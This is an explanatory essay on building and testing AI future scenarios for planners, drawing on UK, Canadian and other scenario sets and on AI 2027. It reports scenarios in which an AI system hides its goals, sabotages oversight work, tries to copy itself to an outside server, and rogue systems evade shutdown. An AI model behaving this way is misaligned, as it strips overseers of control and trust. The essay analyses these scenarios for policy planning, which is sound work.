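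| Branch | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 2 | 1.9 |
| Severe | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |

The severe branch accounts for 5.0 of the 6.9 total expected loss, or about 72 per cent, although it is 19 times less likely than the mild branch. With these losses, it would contribute more than the mild branch at any probability above about 2 per cent. An organisation that plans only for the mild branch because it is more likely ignores most of its expected loss.

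Cass-Beggs and da Mota reason similarly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all relevant cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed human abilities. They argue that even if there were only a 5 per cent chance of either within five years, the consequences would be so large that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan. They use the 5 per cent figure for the sake of argument, not as an estimate.

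One weakness of the sum is that somebody has to choose the loss of 100. Anyone can make an outcome dominate the total by assigning it a large enough loss, so the same reasoning would justify a scenario about an alien invasion. The sum is a good reason to include a severe outcome only if the writers have a defensible account of how it could happen.

The other weakness is that planning can prevent only part of a loss. If the hospital network could prevent half the damage in the mild branch but only a hundredth of it in the severe one, preparing for the mild branch would save 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average, and preparing for the severe branch would save 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If a government could prevent half the damage in both, preparing for the severe branch would save 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, more than twice what preparing for the mild one would. So the government should spend a good part of its effort on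 the severe branch, while the hospital network should probably spend most of its effort on the mild one.

Some AI researchers also expect outcomes to cluster near catastrophe or utopia. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI would be a brief stage, because its developers could immediately run many copies of it at high speed and would soon reach ASI. Nearly everything would then depend on whether people could control the ASI, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite experts who think this may be impossible. *AI 2027* has two endings: in one, AI systems wipe out humanity, and in the other, people keep control and become very rich. If these writers are right, outcomes between catastrophe and utopia get little attention because they are unlikely.

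GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published in October 2023, and their estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never. Many thought it highly unlikely that AI would threaten humanity's existence, though the paper concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule this out. Official opinion has since moved some way towards greater concern. In 2026 GO-Science listed "potentially even existential harms" among its key findings, if governments do not intervene. Scenario writers can't settle this disagreement, but they can avoid taking a side by accident, as they would if they included no severe scenarios or only extreme ones.

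Omitting a scenario can amount to an unstated forecast, because a planner who tests a policy against four or five scenarios and then adopts it has treated everything else as if it will not happen. This can happen even when the writers don't estimate likelihood. GO-Science puts such estimates outside the scope of its 2026 report, and ARL/CNI say they focus on plausibility rather than probability. Every set has to leave out a great deal, and writers may have reasons other than low probability. They may think that the user could do nothing about an outcome, or that another scenario already tests the same weakness. If they give the reason, a user in a different position can disagree with it.

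### Drafting with extreme worlds

Extreme worlds can help the writers even if readers never see them. Schoemaker recommends that a team list its main uncertainties, then put all the outcomes that are good for the organisation's current strategy in one world and all the bad ones in another. The team then looks for reasons why neither world could exist: trends that need more time than the scenario allows, outcomes that contradict each other, and powerful people who would not put up with their situation for long. These worlds rarely pass the checks, so the team discards them and uses what it has learned to write the real scenarios.

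Suppose the hospital network is inclined to train many more people and sign the long contract. In the best world for this plan, AI only assists, few staff lose their jobs, and there are few suppliers, so the contract protects the network when prices rise. In the worst world, AI acts alone, many staff lose their jobs, and many suppliers compete. The network would then have trainees it didn't need and a contract that cost more than the market price. Almost any other hospital would benefit from more suppliers, but this one would have tied itself to a single company.

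When it cut its list from six to four, the network left out this combination because it was more worried about falling out with its only supplier. But the all-bad world shows another weakness in its preferred plan, so the network should test the plan against the omitted combination too.

The all-good world may not last until 2031. If a few suppliers charge high prices for tools that only assist, hospitals and health ministries have strong reason to bring in competitors. If competition grows and the other two outcomes stay the same, the result is the scenario that the network called Open Tools.

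This method produces all-good and all-bad worlds, but these need not be utopias or catastrophes. If nobody on the team lists loss of control over AI as an uncertainty, the all-bad world won't include it. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, argue that ordinary scenario planning has weaknesses in dealing with narrow framing, bias and mistaken ideas about causes. To widen the range of scenarios, they recommend challenging the team's assumptions, studying the motives of the people involved, borrowing from crisis management, and comparing options by how flexible, diverse and insurable they are.

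Crisis management is particularly useful here, because planners can start from the damage and work back to the causes. The hospital network could ask what would leave it unable to read any scans for a month. Possible causes include a rogue AI system, a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy and a court order. In all four cases it would help to have a second supplier and some radiologists who regularly read scans without AI. The board only needs to believe in one of these causes, so it doesn't have to find the rogue AI system believable. This avoids the problem that Schoemaker found with explanations of extreme outcomes, at least for disasters that an organisation can survive.

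### Where three AI scenario sets stop

In the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, the most capable AI was an early AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals. The office listed more radical possibilities separately as "wildcards". It also left out any largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching a good future would require government action, which it had excluded from the scenarios. It did not consider such a future implausible, and described one separately.

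For its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science defined the end points of its scales as the bounds of what is plausible by 2030, not as absolute limits. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. A score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a score of 5 for security still leaves some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it. This keeps the scenarios close to the evidence, but a department cannot use them to test its plans against a halt in AI progress. A halt is also an extreme value of one uncertainty, and it could ruin a budget that depends on AI getting better every year.

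At the other end, Take-Off goes a long way towards catastrophe. The leading AI system has developed the goal of resisting human control, and it secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. In 2023 the UK government said AI would need to do three things to threaten humanity's existence: outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems, and avoid being switched off. By 2030 in Take-Off, the system has done the first two, and GO-Science does not describe anyone trying to switch it off.

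The scenario stops in 2030, before any catastrophe. Only the outlook to 2040 mentions what could follow, including attacks on national infrastructure and, in the most extreme case, a threat to humanity's existence. Stopping in 2030 is useful for stress tests because ministries still exist and can act. But the scenario avoids catastrophe largely because it ends so early. If GO-Science had chosen 2035, as ARL/CNI did, it would have had to decide whether the AI system attacks.

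Take-Off is also harder to use than it looks, because readers know that the AI system is misaligned and the people in the scenario do not. The system hides its goals so well that incidents seem isolated and the fixes seem to work. A department that tests a plan by asking "what would we do about a misaligned AI system in control of the grid?" makes the test too easy. It would be fairer to give the team only the leaked memo and a few odd incidents, and ask whether the plan would lead anyone to investigate.

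None of the four ARL/CNI scenarios includes fully realised AGI, although ARL/CNI wrote in May 2024 that the set ranged from failed AI applications and dangerous outcomes for society to AGI. In Autonomous AI, the most technologically advanced of the four, AI makes discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and people give up more and more of their agency. But ARL/CNI wrote in their planning toolkit that AGI "has not been fully realized" by 2035 in this scenario. A library could therefore test its strategy against all four scenarios and wrongly conclude that the strategy would survive AGI.

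It makes sense for a library to leave human extinction out of its scenarios, since it can't prevent extinction or respond to it. Leaving out AGI is harder to defend, because an AI system that could do everything a research librarian does would affect hiring, training and what the library is for, which are the decisions the scenarios are supposed to inform.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota took the opposite approach, urging governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. Their report came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants, about 30 in all, included security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The call for immediate action is Cass-Beggs and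 da Mota's own view, and not necessarily that of the Privy Council Office or everyone who attended.

They combined five paths for AI capabilities with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations. They chose five, mainly for how well they showed neglected risks:

- In AI Stall, AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025 but easier to control.
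- In Precarious Precipice, AI is advanced but short of AGI, and society depends on it heavily.
- In Hypercompetition, two or more rivals each control an ASI.
- In Hyperpower, one country or company controls the only ASI.
- In Rogue ASI, nobody controls it.

AI Stall fills the gap at the bottom of GO-Science's capability scale. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought a stall unlikely but included it to mark the edge of the range. AI has improved since the workshop, so a stall now would leave the world with more capable systems than the participants had in mind.

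The three scenarios with ASI answer the objection that there is nothing to plan in an extreme world. For Rogue ASI, the proposed response is international cooperation, before the scenario's final date, to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable system. The authors think controlling ASI is highly unlikely on a short timescale. They still included the two scenarios with controllable ASI, for the good reason that some companies and policymakers are aiming for it and somebody should work out what it would be like if they succeeded.

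However, the CIGI scenarios go straight from AI that falls short of AGI to ASI, because their authors expect AGI to last only a short time. A government that disagrees with that forecast has no scenario for several years in which AI can do most office jobs but is not superintelligent. GO-Science's Transformation Economy is close to that world, and it would be very demanding for any finance ministry. Unemployment reaches recession levels, tax revenue from wages falls and welfare costs rise. Security officials may reasonably want to work on the hardest scenarios first, especially if other departments are already working on the milder ones, but a government that used only the CIGI set would be badly prepared for mass unemployment.

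### A similar dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued about extreme scenarios for longer than AI researchers have, and with better data. Much of the argument is about a pathway called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising and the world warms by nearly 5°C by 2100. Its designers intended it as a high-end case, but many later studies described it as "business as usual".

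In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", because it would require about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies implied around 3°C of warming. They worried that treating the worst case as the likely one would make the problem look harder to solve than it is and lead to defeatism. They wanted researchers to keep studying severe outcomes but stop presenting an unlikely pathway as the default.

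Two years later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers were neglecting catastrophe. They called for research on whether climate change could cause mass deaths, societal collapse or human extinction. They were interested in both very high temperatures and how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could trigger one another. The harm would depend on how fragile societies were as well as how much the planet warmed.

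The two papers can both be right, even though one seems to ask for less of the extreme and the other for more. Hausfather and Peters were writing about an extreme value of one uncertainty, emissions, and about how likely people made it sound. Kemp and colleagues were writing about extreme end states, which don't all depend on emissions being that high. A researcher can run hundreds of studies of crop yields at 5°C without asking what happens to a government that can't feed its people at 3°C. A climate scenario set could stop using RCP8.5 as its baseline and add a scenario in which moderate warming brings down several fragile states.

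AI scenario writers can separate the two in the same way. A team that thinks ASI by 2030 too unlikely to include can still write a severe scenario with much weaker AI. GO-Science's Open Frontier contains the beginnings of one. Its capability score is 1, yet rogue AI systems have gathered resources, evaded shutdown and caused service outages. If one of those outages disabled the hospital network's scan-reading system for a month, the network would have a scenario that is worse than Automated Wards but involves no superintelligence.

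## Testing plausibility and deciding whether to give probabilities

The hospital network's board could object that no outage would last a month, because the supplier would repair its system within days or the network would hire radiologists from elsewhere. The writers could answer that every hospital using the same system would be trying to hire the same radiologists. The board and the writers will struggle to settle whether the scenario is plausible unless they agree on what would count against it.

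### What "plausible" means, and to whom

Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, reports that foresight writers treat plausibility as necessary in a scenario but don't agree on how to define or apply it. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence that it could occur. Connell and Keane (2006), who study how people judge plausibility, describe a rough consensus that a plausible event fits what people know to have happened before.

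These definitions can lead to different judgments about AI scenarios. Nobody has seen an AI system run a whole research laboratory, so someone who judges plausibility by past events will hesitate to call that plausible, while someone who asks for evidence could point to systems that already do parts of the job.

Climate researchers also have to judge whether unprecedented events are plausible. *Assessing the plausibility of unprecedented events* (2026) checks simulations of month-long heatwaves in western Europe, about 5°C hotter than existing records, against the laws of physics and historical precedent, and for internal consistency. Researchers can use the laws of physics to test a simulated heatwave even if it breaks every record. AI scenario writers have no such laws for what a regulator or a chief executive will do, so they have to rely more on consistency, causes and incentives.

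Part of the confusion is about how plausibility relates to probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and concluded that scenario writers should stop treating them as alternatives. According to Eidinow and Ramirez's summary of that history in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, "plausibility" could mean a disposition to approve in 1558, and it has kept some of that sense. Probability became a matter of calculation in the eighteenth century, but Thomas Bayes's followers also used it to measure how strongly somebody believes something, which brought the two ideas close together again.

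Eidinow and Ramirez also describe how people arrive at a plausible story. One person tells it, another asks how some part of it could happen, and the first revises it until the second is satisfied. They then take the new version to a third person. This process explains why plausibility depends on who judges. Hospital managers may find a story implausible even after security officials have spent months revising it, because the managers know different things.

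Listeners also respond to how well a story is told and whether it feels right in their culture. Eidinow and Ramirez want scenario planners to get better at telling such stories, but anyone testing a scenario should also be wary of good storytelling, because it can hide a step that doesn't work. Preferences can also influence which scenarios seem plausible. NanoFutures, a US nanotechnology project described in Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014), planned to find out which futures the public preferred and use the answers to refine its scenarios. That helps a team learn what people care about, but a team that keeps revising its scenarios towards what people like may end up calling preferred futures plausible.

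Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, found that users assess plausibility differently depending on the method used to build the scenario. Readers can check whether the scores in a grid fit together, but with a month-by-month story they are more likely to check whether each event follows from the last.

### Plausible, probable and surprising

Scenario planners often ask for "plausible" extremes because they expect the word to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this on 264 graduates. Each participant saw diagrams of what might push COVID-19 deaths and British house prices up or down, and a recent figure for each, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked one group for "plausible"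 values, another for "probable" ones and another for "surprising" ones.

The starting house price was £264,244. These are the average answers from participants who saw the simpler house-price diagram:

| Wording | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £233,000 | £299,000 |
| Plausible | £216,000 | £316,000 |
| Surprising | £192,000 | £366,000 |

"Plausible" seems to have widened the range a little here, but among participants who saw the more complex diagram it gave a slightly narrower range than "probable". With both diagrams combined, Derbyshire and colleagues report a small difference between the two words, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039. A two-sided test would give about an 8 per cent chance of a gap that large if the wording made no difference. They found no significant difference for COVID-19 deaths.

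The evidence that the word "surprising" widens the range is strong for house prices and weaker for deaths, where a few enormous guesses raised the average. The participants worked alone online for about 20 minutes, and most were not experts. A team that spends months on scenarios of AI in 2035 might use the words more carefully.

Even so, the result suggests an easy change to the usual workshop. If the hospital network asks its staff for the highest plausible number of displaced radiographers, it may get the highest number they think is likely. It could instead ask for a surprising number and apply the plausibility tests afterwards. Urueña similarly distinguishes between using plausibility to limit a set of scenarios and using it to open up new ones. Teams that apply the limit too early may miss ideas they were supposed to test.

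### Five tests

A scenario builder can turn these ideas into five tests:

- The parts are consistent with each other, including the numbers.
- Each step has a cause, either in an earlier step or in present conditions.
- The pace fits a measured trend, or the writers explain why it doesn't.
- Each actor follows its incentives, unless the writers give a reason for it to do something else.
- Outside experts who look for a step that fails cannot name one.

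Checking pairs of outcomes tests only the end state, while the test for causes covers the events that lead to it. If hospitals let AI act alone in 2031, somebody must have changed the rules on who signs a scan report, and the scenario should include their reason.

The pace test needs data, such as the trends the Centre for Future Generations collected in early 2025 for its background evidence. The computing power used to train AI had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that the length of software tasks these systems could complete was doubling every seven months.

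CFG assumed that the computing power used in the largest training run would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5 in Take-off, and that growth would then slow in every scenario. Even its fastest scenario has slower growth in computing power than the trend it had measured. This departure from the trend passes the test because CFG explained that electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and delays in sending signals between chips could all slow growth.

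Trends also change. The Government Office for Science reported in 2026 that the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete with about a 50% success rate had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. The starting date looks wrong, since GPT-4, which METR put at about 4 minutes, came out in March 2023. If the rise began then, the doubling time was just under five months, still shorter than the seven months in CFG's evidence.

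Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months would give tasks of about 1,400 hours by February 2030, or eight months of full-time work. Doubling in just under five months would give almost 15,000 hours, or more than seven years. Both rates fit a measured trend, so writers can use the test to catch a scenario that doesn't explain its speed, but not to decide which speed to choose. The measure also covers only software tasks, and a system that fails half the time is no use to a hospital that needs every scan read correctly.

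For the incentive test, writers can ask what each actor wants, what it knows at that point, and what it would lose by acting differently. This catches villains who do harm for no reason and governments that sign a burdensome treaty simply because it would be wise. People sometimes act against their interests out of principle, habit or error, and a scenario can include this if it gives the reason. Otherwise, writers could make anything happen by having somebody behave oddly at the right moment.

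The expert test asks for a failing step because a general question ("do you find this plausible?") rules out very little. The UK government's experts could not agree in 2023 whether artificial general intelligence would ever arrive, and the range of plausible futures was still wide in June 2026, when GO-Science, with the help of experts from government, academia and industry, published three trajectories that it considered plausible for 2030:

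| Trajectory | What AI can do by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A hospital network that accepted anything in this range as plausible would have to accept both a world in which it needs nearly all its present staff and one in which AI outperforms its consultants at nearly all their mental work, about four years after publication. It is more useful to ask each expert about a particular step, because a specialist in medical regulation can know that a certain approval takes three years without having any opinion about superintelligence.

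CFG used both kinds of question with its 20 outside experts. It asked specialists about their own fields, for example whether someone could use advanced AI to develop biological weapons. It also admitted that judgements of plausibility vary between people, and hoped that a varied group would find what its own team had missed. It left out people with direct links to the AI industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests. That was reasonable, but people who work at AI companies are the most likely to know when a company would delay a product or ignore its security team. A scenario builder could ask them about those decisions and give less weight to their views on whether the industry needs regulation.

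### The tests applied to *AI 2027*

One passage of *AI 2027* covers early 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built Agent-2, an AI model that speeds up the company's research. OpenBrain keeps the model from the public and lets only a small group know everything it can do. China steals the model anyway and uses it to improve its data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers are mostly consistent. They put 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials in the group that knows about Agent-2, and the teams they list add up to those totals. Their figures for China's computing power also add up. It doubles in the year to mid-2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to 3 million. Smuggled chips account for 450,000 of the increase, Chinese factories for 800,000 and legal imports for 250,000.

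China has a strong motive to steal the model because it has less computing power than the United States. It already has spies inside the project, many of whom it has coerced, for instance by threatening their families in China. This explains the theft better than a brilliant hacker introduced only to make it happen.

OpenBrain also has good reasons to keep Agent-2 to itself. The model is more useful for research than as a product, further training is still improving it quickly, and companies often wait a few months before releasing a model. The company wants to stay on good terms with the White House, which can cut red tape, help with security and perhaps slow down OpenBrain's competitors. Kokotajlo and Lifland even explain that Congress and the courts don't intervene because they are too slow, too divided and too poorly informed.

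The security arrangements are less convincing. Before the theft, OpenBrain's security team cannot introduce most measures that would slow down research. Later, to protect the next model, the company closes many of the fast internet connections from its data centres, which makes theft much harder and barely slows its progress. If the measure had so little effect on research, OpenBrain had good reason to take it before Agent-2 was stolen. Perhaps managers underestimated the danger until something went wrong, as they often do. That would be an acceptable explanation, but the scenario needs to include it, because the Chinese project depends on the theft.

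The pace is the hardest part to check. Agent-3, the next model, makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and computing power for the other half, so they conclude that overall progress roughly doubles in speed. Their own figures give 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times the speed, so they slightly understate the effect. The factor of four matters more, and they call it an uncertain best guess. A trend in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't show how much faster a laboratory would make discoveries, because its experiments still take time and computing power.

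An outside expert might also question how quickly China benefits from the theft. Within about a month, its data centres run almost as efficiently as the American ones, despite using a mixture of lower-quality chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this mainly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 is good at. Few people other than engineers who have run such a data centre could say whether a month is reasonable.

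So the passage does well on consistency, causes and most incentives, but its account of security has a gap, and it assumes a speed that nobody has measured. Even if the passage were entirely plausible, it could still be unlikely.

### Why detail makes a story less likely and easier to believe

If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence is about 35 per cent likely (0.9¹⁰). With twenty such steps, it is about 12 per cent likely (0.9²⁰). For a sequence of twenty steps to be as likely as not, each would have to be about 97 per cent likely. Adding any detail that could turn out differently lowers the probability further, however reasonable the detail looks.

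Readers often react in the opposite way. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

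Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together.

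Some critics of the Linda problem say that students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. This can't easily explain the Poland result, because each group saw only one version of the question. More likely, the analysts found it hard to imagine why relations would break down until they read a reason in the question. Scenario writers routinely supply reasons, and the test for causes requires them to, so a scenario that passes the test will often seem more probable than it is.

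A detail that supplies a missing cause makes a story easier to believe. But people sometimes reject a whole AI disaster story because of one step, perhaps because they know that step is doubtful. Neither reaction measures how likely the end state is.

In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department signs an Other Transaction Authority contract with OpenBrain, a detail that doesn't make the scenario more probable. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not at all confident that this is the most likely arrangement, and that they chose something specific to be concrete. If a government contract of some kind were 70 per cent likely, and 40 per cent likely to be of this kind, specifying the kind would reduce the probability to 28 per cent. That reduction matters only to readers who care about the kind of contract. Writers who want to keep such a detail can add a similar note, so that nobody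 rejects the end state because the detail was wrong.

A low probability for one path doesn't mean a low probability for its end state, because other paths may lead there. If a twenty-step path to AI acting alone in hospitals has a probability of 12 per cent, and two mutually exclusive alternatives have probabilities of 15 and 10 per cent, the end state has a probability of at least 37 per cent. A sceptic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a probability of 90 per cent. Hospitals sign ordinary supply contracts every week, although each contract needs a long series of approvals that could go wrong. A figure of 90 per cent would be far too low for most of those approvals.

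### The case for leaving probabilities out

GO-Science and CFG left out probabilities for different reasons. GO-Science considered estimating likelihood outside the scope of its report. It also argued that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there, rather than which future was more probable.

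Shell's planners had another reason for not giving probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and the planners didn't believe that anybody could write such a list for the distant future. This objection applies fairly strongly to GO-Science's scenarios, because GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several of them or to move from one to another. Giving Slow Burn 30 per cent and Take-Off 10 per cent would make little sense unless somebody first decided which mixed futures counted as which scenario.

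That is an argument against percentages for whole scenarios, but it doesn't rule out other statements about likelihood. GO-Science itself says AI will likely be more autonomous by 2030 and expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. If it can make those judgements, it could also say which of its scenarios depart furthest from them. Deep uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range and explain how weak the evidence is, but a planner who has to spend a fixed budget will weigh the scenarios against each other anyway.

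### The case for giving them

In 2008, Morgan and Keith argued that storylines without probabilities mislead people who use scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems and the harder people find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Without probabilities, readers still form a view of what is likely. They may treat all the scenarios as equally likely, assume the middle one is the forecast, or remember only the most vivid.

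CFG's own figures show how this can go wrong. One of its measures is RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks scored so that 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a median of 1.21 for the best score at the end of 2025, the same figure CFG gave its Take-off scenario. So the forecasters thought AI was about as likely as not to beat the Take-off figure in the first year. This was one benchmark over a short period, and the scenarios differ much more in later years. But a minister who assumed that Take-off was a remote extreme even in the first year would have misjudged what forecasters expected, and CFG gave no likelihoods that could have corrected the mistake.

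Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. They say in their first footnote that the scenario shows something like their mode, the most likely outcome. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, the date by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance it will have arrived, is somewhat later. The median is later than the mode because the technology can't arrive in the past but could take decades, so the possible dates stretch much further after the most likely one than before it.

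A forecaster with these invented probabilities would have the same kind of gap:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Spread over later years, or never | 48% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029. A scenario set in 2027 would depict the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the technology will arrive later or not at all. A ministry that read 2027 as the expected date would prepare too hastily, but one that dismissed the scenario because it expected a later date would ignore a one-in-four chance of having to act by the end of 2027.

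A single detailed path therefore needs an accompanying statement about dates. *AI 2027* has one in a footnote, but people who hear about the scenario second-hand will probably remember only the year in its title.

### Between a percentage for every scenario and none at all

Organisations can give probabilities for particular events without giving one for each complete story. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, argue that plausibility combines how likely something is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. They recommend stating both, with the likelihood given as an imprecise probability. The hospital network might say that there is a 30 to 50 per cent chance that regulators will let AI issue scan results without a clinician's signature by 2029, but that the evidence is weak because no regulator has announced a decision.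 If the evidence for the same range were strong, the network would have less to gain from waiting for news.

The network could also make conditional forecasts. Its managers may have no idea how capable AI will be in 2031, but they may know quite well what hospitals would do if regulators dropped the signature requirement. A conditional forecast uses that knowledge without making them predict whether regulators will drop it.

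Writers can also put a probability on the event that separates two branches, such as the 2027 training run in CFG's Plateau scenario. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the run succeeds and later compare their estimates with the result. It would be much harder to check a probability for everything in the ending that follows. CFG's background evidence includes a similar estimate, in which forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2035. One of CFG's Arms Race endings includes such an invasion, but that doesn't make the ending 30 per cent likely, because an invasion could happen without the AI race that precedes it in the scenario.

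Suppose that the hospital network is deciding whether to train fifty extra radiographers, and that it makes these estimates:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Regulators drop the signature by 2029 | 30–50% |
| If so, most hospitals let AI act alone by 2031 | 60–80% |
| If so, many radiographers lose their jobs | 30–50% |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 5 per cent, and multiplying the high ones gives 20 per cent. The network can then work out what probability would change its decision. Suppose training the radiographers would save £3 million on temporary staff if they are needed and waste £12 million if they are not. The expected saving equals the expected waste when the chance of not needing them is 20 per cent, because 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12. On these figures the board could approve the training without agreeing on a single probability, since even the highest estimate only reaches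 the break-even point.

But the table covers only one way for radiographers to lose their jobs. Hospitals might also need fewer radiographers if clinicians still signed every report but AI made each clinician much faster. If that added even 5 percentage points, the top of the range would pass the break-even point, and the board would have to investigate that possibility or train fewer people.

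## Mixing good and bad developments in each scenario

Suppose the hospital network's board members read its four scenarios. They all like Open Tools best, in which AI only assists, staff keep their jobs, and competing suppliers keep prices down. Nobody likes Automated Wards, in which AI acts alone, many staff lose their jobs, and a few suppliers control the market. At the next meeting, half the board wants a plan for reaching Open Tools and the other half wants one for avoiding Automated Wards.

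By then, nobody is asking how the training plan and the long contract would fare in each scenario. So they miss that the contract does badly in Open Tools, where prices fall but the network is committed to a supplier that doesn't have to lower its own. A particular plan can fail even in a scenario that is good for hospitals in general.

If one scenario is plainly best, readers tend to adopt it as a goal, treat the worst one as a warning, and stop comparing the conditions each scenario describes. Writers mix good and bad developments in each scenario to prevent this. Ramirez and colleagues warn against confusing scenarios with strategy, which is easy to do when adopting the best scenario as a goal, but they don't compare cheerful scenarios with grim ones. ARL/CNI address the problem more directly by telling readers to "avoid choosing a preferred scenario". Neither source offers evidence of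 how readers behave, so the case for mixing good and bad developments rests on practitioners' judgement.

### Balance within a scenario and across a set

A set of scenarios can be balanced because some turn out well and others badly, or because each one contains both gains and losses. A set with one cheerful scenario and one grim one is balanced only in the first sense, and readers will know immediately which scenario they want. A writer can check for this problem by asking whether one scenario dominates another, which in economics means that it is at least as good for every group it affects and better for at least one.

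In 2023 the Government Office for Science called its scenarios AI Disappoints, AI Wild West, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI on a Knife Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI. These names all sound like warnings, while the 2026 names are more neutral. The office renamed AI Wild West to Open Frontier and added more about the opportunities that open-weight models offer. It also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off and added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

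Most developments in Augmented Growth are good, so it mainly adds balance across the set of scenarios. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting many jobs. The bad developments are smaller. Many workers lose skills and struggle whenever AI systems fail, some lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding, and suspicion grows that certain countries are evading international safety standards. Take-Off mixes good and bad more evenly, since its scientific advances and economic boom come with an AI system that resists human control.

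GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes. "Distribution" covers how many companies and countries develop the most advanced AI, and how easily everyone else can use it. The last row shows whether a high score is good:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
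| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| *Is a high score good?* | Depends | Depends | Nearly always | Depends | Bad for most people | Nearly always |

These scores come from the headings of the scenario narratives. The written descriptions of the charts give slightly different scores, such as about 4 for cooperation in Augmented Growth.

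Security and cooperation are good in themselves for nearly everyone. At the low end of the security axis, AI systems evade human control and malicious use is widespread. At the low end of the cooperation axis, countries fight over AI. But a dictator's surveillance system could also count towards a high security score, if it does exactly what its operator wants. GO-Science also points out that people give secure systems more autonomy, which can lead to more job losses.

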